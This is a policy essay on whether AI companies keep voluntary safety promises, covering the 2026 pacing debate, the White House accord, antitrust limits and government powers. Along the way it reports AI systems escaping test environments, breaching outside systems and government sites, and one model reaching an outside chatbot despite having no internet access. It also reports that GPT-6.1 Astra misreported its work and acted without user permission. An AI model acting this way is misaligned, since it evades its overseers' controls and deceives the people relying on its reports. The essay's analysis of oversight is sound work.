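*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that made the commitments on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Rivals had no way of knowing whether those 11 had kept their promise. The zeros do not prove that any of them broke it, because a company could guard its weights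 well without saying so publicly.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which state the dangers a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds, though each company chooses its own. By the end of 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had counted 12 companies with published frameworks.

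AI companies' voluntary promises have been hard to enforce. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing details of safety testing. Google said it was meeting its commitments, and no one had the authority to decide whether it was.

Companies have also rewritten their frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 revision lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. The assurance game predicts both changes, since neither company had reason to expect the others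 to hold back.

The Future of Life Institute graded eight AI developers in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+. Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies got a D or slightly worse, and no company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of systems more capable than humans. The institute is a campaign group and probably grades strictly, which would affect the grades more than the ranking.

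### The incidents and the call to slow down

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of testing environments and entered real computer systems. Both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). OpenAI also paused some training in August, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Models from Google and Meta had also penetrated other companies' systems during tests, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

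Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

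Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor but feared that it would as the pressure grew, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. This complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. He left after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, and giving up that money makes his warning harder to dismiss as marketing. His resignation drew enormous attention, but there is little evidence that it changed how either company trained its models.

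Four days later Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He said he had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical group, sacrificing themselves for the group's success. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet, potentially doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

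Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous one might behave. Today's models can, so an extra year or two would be useful. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. The evaluators check whether it keeps its safety promises, examine how it trains its models and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way.
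2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone. Altman replied that day that OpenAI would do the same, in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

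Elon Musk, who runs xAI (now part of SpaceX and also called SpaceXAI), wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Despite the friendly reply, this is a large disagreement with Amodei. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse, but it doesn't address Amodei's first worry, because a company can still use the unreleased model to build the next one. The summer's break-ins also happened during testing, before any release.

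The companies also had not settled what they would be agreeing to. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht points out that a "paced" company might be one whose models stay below some level of ability, or one that limits the share of its computing power it spends developing new systems. A pact also needs a way to check compliance and a government willing to bind any company that refuses. Leicht thinks that if even one major developer defected, the world would face almost as much risk as before.

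By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). This is the clearest change in company conduct to follow from the September essay. It makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not by itself slow development.

### A model withheld

OpenAI went further in late September, two weeks after Altman's reply, when it suspended training of its most powerful models. It did so because one of them, which was not supposed to have internet access, had exploited a flaw in the network settings to get answers from an outside chatbot. The Korea Times reports that training was to resume only when the company was confident it had fixed the problem.

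On 28 September OpenAI said that it would not release a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. The model misreported what it had and hadn't done more often than its predecessor, and it sometimes started tasks without the user's permission, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A model that stays strictly within its instructions may give up when it meets an obstacle, and GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting.

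OpenAI showed real restraint by giving up a finished product in the middle of a race. But it planned to use the same base for further training and later GPT-6 models, so the decision delayed a release more than development. OpenAI also acted in response to its own tests, and its decision did not depend on any agreement with Anthropic. A company has good commercial reasons not to sell a product that lies about its work, but commercial interests will not always align with public safety.

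### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The next day, 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page document at the White House. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which asks each company for four layers of control:

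- internal controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding". A former negotiator for the US committee that reviews foreign investment wrote Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. By law, that committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the accord, the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. The negotiator thinks any government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can break such a promise, and considers the accord less detailed than the 2023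 commitments. The accord's closing lines are firmer, stating that the companies "are committed to doing this", but they set no deadline or penalty.

The accord also has practical gaps. It doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose its own. The auditor's reports go to the company's board, with no duty to show them to the government or the public. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei had wanted evaluators to examine how companies train their models, but the accord's auditors check only whether a company's controls work as the company intends. The accord doesn't address pacing either, as the AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out in Nautilus.

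Although Meta and Nvidia had not joined the September exchange about pacing, their leaders have now signed the accord, which calls for outside audits. Amodei wrote in November that the accord advocated steps similar to his own. But Anthropic had promised those steps before the White House meeting, and OpenAI had withheld its model the day before the meeting, so neither action can be credited to the accord.

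### Competitors who agree to compete less

American antitrust law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back a product. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, and asked to represent subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed on 12 September to slow down, and that subscribers will get less for their money. The complaint also cites the July statement in which AI company employees described intense pressure not to slow down alone (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

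The plaintiffs, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, say the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They call this a shortcut, and do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption.

In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that this defence contradicted the basic policy of antitrust law. If courts treated AI the same way, companies could not defend a private agreement to slow its development by arguing that the technology is dangerous.

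The suit's plaintiffs still have to prove that there was an agreement, which will be difficult. In the September exchange, executives publicly supported pacing without having defined it, so their posts were weak both as a safety pact and as evidence of a conspiracy.

Amodei had anticipated the problem, and in his essay he asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which officials would not need to attend. Altman said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. Each is right about some kinds of work. Companies can usually share a method for detecting deception in a model without harming competition. But pacing needs a much riskier kind of agreement, such as one that nobody will train a model above a certain size for a year.

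A waiver might also protect the companies less than it seems, because private subscribers could still sue for three times their losses even if the Justice Department promised not to prosecute. The president's signature on the accord would not help much either, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not defend an unlawful price scheme by showing that officials had known of it and tacitly approved. Reliable protection has to come from a law, such as the Defense Production Act of 1950, which the government used during the Covid-19 pandemic to let medical suppliers coordinate under its supervision.

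Regulators could also publish guidance on what companies can legally discuss with each other. That would probably be enough to let them set common testing standards, but a joint agreement to limit the pace of AI development would still be open to legal challenge.

A self-regulation pact needs a penalty for companies that leave, but under antitrust law companies risk a penalty for joining. Without help from Congress, the antitrust case against them gets stronger as their promises become more serious and enforceable.

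### What a government can order

In June 2026, a US export-control order forced Anthropic to take two models offline, showing how much faster the government can act when it wants to. It did not need the agreement of Anthropic's rivals or a vote in Congress. The order barred only foreigners, but such a ban can affect everyone because an online service cannot easily verify each customer's nationality.

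Export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they are a poor tool for limiting what a company trains in its own data centres. That would probably require a new law. Still, the order is hard to reconcile with the argument from distrust. Public trust in Washington was near its lowest in June, when the administration took two frontier models out of use. The same administration declined to slow the industry in September because its aims had changed.

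Courts and state governments can also pressure companies. The attorney general of Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without additional safeguards. On the day of the accord, a legal non-profit in California sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. If such cases succeed, they could impose penalties, which the companies' own promises lack, but courts usually act only after the harm and only against the company being sued.

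### How far voluntary action could go

The best argument for voluntary action is that only AI companies can act fast enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as wise but very slow, and says that in four years AI went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. OpenAI could withhold GPT-6.1 Astra based on its own tests, before any legislature had heard of the problem. Its staff also knew things that outsiders did not. Australia learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a government website in June.

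Voluntary rules can also become law. Amodei thinks companies should adopt them alongside legislation, because passing laws takes time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In September 2025, after companies had been publishing safety frameworks for two years, California required the largest developers to publish one and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. The fines are small for a leading AI company, but compliance is now a legal duty. In November 2026, Amodei proposed that federal law require embedded evaluators and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Lawmakers will find it easier to require a practice that at least one company has already tried.

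Amodei also believes in a "race to the top". When Anthropic hires someone who chose it for a particular safety practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but suspects that some recruits name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. His more serious objection is that a company has to stay near the front to have this influence, which pushes everyone to build superintelligence faster. He thinks the influence isn't worth that if even the best safety practices are still inadequate.

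The first argument against relying on companies is that the accord has no penalty for breaking it. By early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both loosened earlier promises because of what competitors might do, and nothing in the accord would stop them from doing so again. Both were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may be less willing than the founders to accept a voluntary delay. Marcus reads the accord as an agreement not to be regulated, and a weak pledge can make things worse if it persuades legislators that the problem is already being handled.

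American promises also do not bind Chinese developers, although some have made safety pledges of their own. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments, and DeepSeek and 16 other companies signed a Chinese set in December 2024. But the Chinese government dismissed the September call to slow down, and Amodei does not rely on Chinese goodwill. He wants governments to keep advanced chips from China and prevent Chinese companies from copying American models, so his plan for private restraint depends on governments to protect the companies that hold back. Scott Singer, Leicht's co-author, thinks the Chinese government could change its mind if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

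Distrust also affects voluntary restraint, since most Americans have little confidence that companies will develop AI responsibly. People who doubt a company's motives will doubt its announcement that it has slowed down, and so will its rivals. Embedded evaluators are meant to address that doubt and could make a company's promises much easier to check. But as Amodei describes the job, evaluators verify, assess and report, so one who finds that a company has broken a promise can tell people about it but cannot stop the training run.
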